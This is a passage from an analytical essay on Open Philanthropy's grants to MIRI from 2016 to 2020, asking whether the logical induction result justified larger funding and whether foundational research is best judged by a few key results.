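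The reviewer's praise is a weaker answer to Dewey's other doubts. A reviewer can rightly admire a theorem that never applies to a real AI system, and even a useful theory might add little if training on human reasoning works. The reviewer may have addressed these points, but outsiders cannot tell because Open Philanthropy did not publish the review with the writeup, although it had released anonymized reviews the year before. It also did not name the reviewer, or report exactly what the reviewer had praised or how many researchers it had asked. That number matters because one enthusiast among two people asked would be much better evidence than one among twenty.

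Open Philanthropy's second reason was that a large grant to MIRI would stand out less than it would have in 2016. It had made few grants in AI safety then, and it worried that a large one to MIRI would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended. By October 2017 it had made several more. This could have justified some increase even if its opinion of the research had stayed the same. The writeup does not divide the increase between the two reasons, so readers can't tell from it how much was due to the review.

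### How large was the grant?

The grant paid $1.25 million a year. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, this was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend each year from 2018 to 2020, which implies an annual budget of about $2.5 million. The money was conditional on MIRI being able to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing more than half of an organization's funding, to keep it from depending too heavily on one donor. Open Philanthropy was open to giving more if MIRI found good uses for the money and other donors kept pace.

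The 2016 grant had covered about a quarter of MIRI's budget. The 2017 grant left MIRI to raise an equal amount from others. It was larger in total than the two-year option Open Philanthropy had declined in 2016, but even after the favourable review, it provided less than the $1.5 million a year that option would have given MIRI.

### Later grants

Open Philanthropy's support kept growing until 2020, but its published explanations became much shorter.

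| Year | Amount | Term | Stated basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | The figure that best signalled its attitude to MIRI |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | About half of MIRI's annual budget |
| 2018 | $150,000 | Not stated | A project to retrain people for AI safety work |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Averaged votes of a committee |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | The same committee's judgment |

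In 2019, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $2,112,500 on top of the 2017 grant, then added $540,000 that November. MIRI (2019) explained that Open Philanthropy had started using a committee of its staff and trusted outside advisers to set the size of grants to several large organizations in the effective altruism community. Each member voted for an amount, and the average became the grant. On its grant page, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Open Philanthropy wrote only that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in its earlier writeups.

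Open Philanthropy gave almost word for word the same explanation for the 2020 grant, which was twice the size of the 2017 one. It didn't mention logical induction or the in-depth reassessment it had planned for 2018 on either page. The growth in funding is therefore poor evidence that its opinion of the research kept improving. MIRI was also growing much larger, and its spending reached $7.7 million in 2020.

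MIRI (2020) reported that the 2020 award and the second half of the 2019 grant together covered roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. Of the 2020 award, $1.46 million was due to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, through a new partnership with Open Philanthropy. The rest works out at about half of the budgets, which is the usual limit. Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership, and other funders supplied Delo's share.

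The 2020 grant appears to have been the last. The five awards total $14,756,250, consistent with the figure of over $14.7 million as of July 2022 on the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page. MIRI's later funding updates mention no newer grant from Open Philanthropy.

MIRI had less need of one for a while. It began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020, and MIRI (2024) explained that its own research and the wider field's had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". It turned to warning policymakers and the public about advanced AI, and paid for its work partly with the large donations it received in 2020 and 2021. When MIRI (2025) launched its first fundraiser in six years, it did not know how many of its past funders would support the new work.

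Dustin Moskovitz, one of the people behind the earlier grants, gave MIRI $10 million in early 2026, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched the organization that became Open Philanthropy, and Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that their fortune has supplied most of its money. MIRI credited the 2026 gift to him personally. By then MIRI did only a small amount of technical alignment research, so the gift is weak evidence of what he thought of logical induction.

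## Does the episode show that foundational research should be judged by a few key results?

Open Philanthropy never drew a general lesson from its 2017 decision about how to judge research. Others have drawn one from the episode, and their argument is roughly this:

1. Most of the value of foundational research comes from a few rare results.
2. Counting a group's papers does not reveal whether it has produced one of them.
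3. Qualified experts can recognize such a result when they read it.
4. Funders should therefore judge a foundational research group by its best results.

Funders pay for future work, so the conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that a group with one important result is likely to produce more.

### Do rare successes matter most?

In *Hits-based giving*, an essay for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) argued that a few enormous successes may account for much of the good philanthropy does. In his example, a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths is as good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. He was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the possible benefit was large enough. His historical cases included the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine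 McCormick's funding of early research on the contraceptive pill.

Karnofsky acknowledged that survivorship bias might make such cases look more typical than they are, but replied that each of these funders would have been on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists interested in the same issue, so he had not picked winners from a huge field. This is only a partial answer because it addresses the number of funders, not the number of failed projects each one paid for.

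The current version of Coefficient Giving's essay *Hits-Based Giving* adds an example from science. In 2017 the organization began supporting David Baker's laboratory, which wanted to use machine learning to design proteins, and Baker shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. Coefficient Giving also says that many of the science projects it funds end without materially advancing their field. Both observations fit the idea that a few results account for most of the value. But Baker was already a leader in his field, so the decision to fund him relied on a long record rather than one result.

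The idea that hits matter most cannot explain why Open Philanthropy treated MIRI differently in 2017. Karnofsky published his essay in April 2016, about five months before MIRI announced the $500,000 grant. Open Philanthropy therefore already believed in betting on unlikely successes when it was still unpersuaded that MIRI deserved a large grant.

The essay partly supports acting on one enthusiastic review. Karnofsky thought it would be a bad sign if no experts agreed with a funder, but he also thought a funder must sometimes side with some experts against others. But his ideal grant began with a trusted staff member who knew the subject deeply and was very excited about it. In MIRI's case, the enthusiast was an outsider, and Dewey, the staff member who had studied the agenda at length, was doubtful.

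### The 2016 review did not count papers

Open Philanthropy was already judging MIRI by a few key results in 2016, rather than by counting its papers. Its review that year examined five results that MIRI considered among its best. Even the best received of them, the HOL paper, gave a funder reason to doubt the agenda, because the technical advisers who read it doubted that it mattered for safety.

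The misreading appeared within months. In November 2016, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained a personal donation in *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year* (Cotton-Barratt 2016). He somewhat agreed with Open Philanthropy's review but called its comparison of MIRI with an unsupervised graduate student "bemusingly unfair". He thought MIRI's output might match that of some of the most talented mathematics students he knew at Oxford.

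Cotton-Barratt's post originally referred to progress "in the metric of papers written, say". A commenter then criticized Open Philanthropy for measuring fundamental research by the number of papers. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the four technical advisers, replied that this "was definitely not our process". Cotton-Barratt accepted some of the blame for the confusion and removed the phrase.

His better reason for complaining was that he thought the reviewers had mainly assessed how technically impressive the theorems were, which is often a decent guide to the ability of the people who prove them. He was more interested in whether MIRI was building a useful theory. He argued that stating an informal problem precisely can be the hard part, and that solving it may then be easy.

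Steinhardt answered that he and at least some of the other reviewers cared a lot about theory-building. He quoted the external review of "Inductive Coherence" that had questioned whether the paper's definitions were the right ones, which is a criticism of the theory rather than of how difficult the proofs were. He also argued that nobody can assess definitions apart from the theory people manage to build on them.

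Cotton-Barratt conceded that he had not researched the matter fully and that the review had been significantly concerned with theory. The remaining disagreement was about how to treat work whose value its creators cannot explain clearly. He tended to give MIRI the benefit of the doubt, whereas he thought Open Philanthropy suspected that there might not be much to explain. He had considered decision theory fairly irrelevant to AI safety, and MIRI staff repeatedly failed to convey to him how it could matter before succeeding more than a year later. Even so, he counted a failed explanation as some evidence against an idea, since he thought correct and natural ideas are usually easier to explain.

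### Judging parts and judging the whole

The two assessments differed mainly in the work being reviewed. In 2016 the reviewers read individual papers from an unfinished line of research. In 2017 an expert who was already interested in AI safety reviewed a finished theory that solved the problem those papers had each addressed in part.

The best evidence for waiting for the finished theory is that two papers which reviewers considered slight led to logical induction.

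The objection is that this is obvious only in hindsight. Most minor papers do not lead to anything better, and a reviewer has no simple way to tell which ones will.

The history also shows why research shouldn't be judged only by its best results. A funder who paid only for finished syntheses would have had no reason to support Garrabrant during the years of smaller results that led him to the main idea. Judging by key results therefore works better for rewarding completed work than for deciding which unfinished work to fund.

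Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, argued in the comments on Cotton-Barratt's post that research begins as one person's vague idea and then becomes an intuition that a few colleagues share. It may later become work that many people in the field read but disagree about, and finally work whose value the whole field recognizes. She added that much of it proves illusory along the way. Following the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, she argued that nothing in a young field has yet reached universal recognition, and she considered AI safety such a field.

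Salamon agreed that most of the value comes from rare successes, but she did not conclude that funders should look for them. She thought evaluations in such a field were unreliable, and that researchers who needed to please evaluators might avoid the most promising questions. She therefore favoured secure funding that let researchers choose their own approaches. Her position would benefit MIRI, but it also points to a problem with judging research by a few key results. A rare insight may be worth more in a younger, more confused field, but it is also harder for an expert to recognize there.

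### How much does one good review prove?

The weight a favourable review deserves depends heavily on how the funder obtained it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a piece of research has a 10% chance of being valuable. A qualified reviewer will be very positive 30% of the time if it is valuable and 10% of the time if it is not.

If the funder picks one reviewer at random and gets a very positive review, the chance that the work is valuable becomes

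(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 25%.

Now suppose that ten people review the work independently, and the funder learns only that at least one was very positive. This would happen about 97% of the time with valuable work (1 − 0.7¹⁰) and about 65% of the time with other work (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Because it is likely in either case, it raises the chance that the work is valuable only to about 14%. If the funder also learns that the other nine were not very positive, that chance falls well below its starting value.

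| What the funder learns | Chance that the work is valuable |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| One randomly chosen reviewer was very positive | 25% |
| At least one of ten reviewers was very positive | 14% |
| Exactly one of ten reviewers was very positive | 3% |

The reviewer's standing mattered so much in 2017 because the result also depends on how rarely the reviewer praises weak work. If a very demanding reviewer is very positive about roughly 30% of valuable work but only 2% of work that is not valuable, one very positive review, chosen at random, raises the chance that the work is valuable to about 63%.

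Open Philanthropy did not report how many people it had asked, so it is hard to say which row best describes logical induction. Its earlier failure to find anyone similarly enthusiastic does not answer the question, because most of the people it consulted before September 2016 could not have read "Logical Induction".

Experiments at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, give some idea of how much qualified reviewers disagree. In 2014 its program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of these papers, and each rejected more than half the papers the other accepted. The conference was much larger when it repeated the experiment in 2021, but the results were similar.

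Cortes and Lawrence later checked how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers. Reviewers' quality scores predicted citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. This gives some reason to doubt that funders can rely on experts to recognize rare successes. However, citations are a crude measure of value, especially for work as far from the mainstream as MIRI's, and conference reviewers may have less time than an expert whom a funder asks about a single result.

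Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, suggested why they might miss some. He thought the purpose of MIRI's research was "deconfusion", or being able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. Such results usually sound obvious once stated, so it is hard to make them look impressive. Logical induction excited him because people could now write down a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody could do a few years earlier, and not because of any particular theorem or algorithm. If he is right, a reviewer might admire the mathematics for reasons that have little to do with why MIRI valued it.

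### A good theorem may not be a useful one

Knowing for certain how good "Logical Induction" is would not settle whether it helps make AI safe. In 2016 the technical advisers firmly agreed that agent foundations research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning.

Ten of those years have now passed, and the leading AI systems are all based on deep learning. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, reported in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll in fall 2023. Their median estimate was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away, which would be around 2032. By October 2026, MIRI was writing about calls from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible industry slowdown. The advisers' condition looks much more likely to be met than it did in 2016.

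Soares never expected machine learning researchers to use logical induction directly. He hoped that clearer concepts would eventually help AI developers understand the problem they had to solve. But he also wrote that if deep learning was already close to producing general AI, most of MIRI's potential impact would have to come from work that applied directly to deep learning systems, and he did not claim that logical induction applied to them in this way. His view here was close to the advisers', although he was less sure that AI would arrive so soon. The 2017 reviewer may have had an answer to this concern, but did not give one when praising the result.

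### Did one result predict others?

MIRI was already changing direction when it received the 2017 grant. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* lists agent foundations as a main focus from 2013 and a new, engineering-heavy set of alignment projects as the primary focus from 2017 to 2020. The new projects included a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the method by which neural networks learn from their errors. MIRI wanted the alternative to be transparent from the start. Its researchers tested their ideas in software, much of it written in Haskell.

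Soares said that the new work was continuous with the old, and that anyone who was not excited about logical inductors would probably not be excited about it either. But the ideas for the new work came from Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, whereas Garrabrant had made the central discovery behind logical induction. A funder who expected MIRI to repeat its success was therefore betting partly on different people with a different method.

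Outsiders could see little of this work. MIRI had been withholding more of its results since early 2017, and in November 2018 Soares announced that most research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would release a result only if they explicitly decided to, usually because they expected its release to have a specific safety benefit.

Soares gave several reasons. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas took time that its researchers could spend on new ones. He also worried that a better understanding of how to align AI might help others make AI more powerful. Researchers had avoided whole areas of thought when they knew their ideas might become public, and they reported thinking more freely in closed retreats. He compared MIRI's unfinished research to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which were much less useful to other physicists than the equations James Clerk Maxwell later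 derived from them.

He acknowledged substantial drawbacks, including that prospective donors would find it harder to tell whether MIRI's work was worth supporting. This affected those who judged MIRI by its best results as much as those who counted its papers, because an expert cannot recognize an important result without seeing it. MIRI's confidentiality had already caused a similar problem in the 2016 review.

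Donors without private access had to rely on what MIRI told them. In *2018 in Review* (2019), MIRI called 2018 "a great year" and wrote that its research had "continued apace". In December 2019 it reported "steady progress" on the new projects, though it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make it their main focus. He didn't know whether the execution was poor, the problem was too hard, or the theory was flawed.

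That failure is evidence against assuming that a group with one important result will produce more. It does not settle the value of agent foundations, which MIRI continued to study alongside the new projects. In 2020 MIRI considered two pieces of theory its most interesting public work of the year. Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" are a way to describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. "Infra-Bayesianism", by Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with reasoners whose hypotheses may all be wrong. Kosoy and Appel also published a journal article that had grown out of "Optimal Predictors", the unfinished draft that had divided reviewers in 2016.

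This evidence is thin, but it suggests that logical induction was a better guide to Garrabrant's later work than to MIRI's main research program. In comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and credited it with ideas that had become foundational to wider discussions of agency. That is the personal opinion of someone who is hardly neutral, and MIRI's leaders have been less positive about the research as a whole.

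Coefficient Giving now reports that one of its most consistent findings is that past performance predicts future results. It also tries to fund only grantees with clear goals and "legible outputs". MIRI's main research after 2018 would have had difficulty meeting the requirement for legible outputs, but Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI in 2020, while most of that research was still private. Open Philanthropy may have seen more of the research than the public did.

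After MIRI turned to policy and communications, the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, left in June 2024 to continue its research independently. A funder who wanted more work like logical induction would then have had to support the researchers separately.
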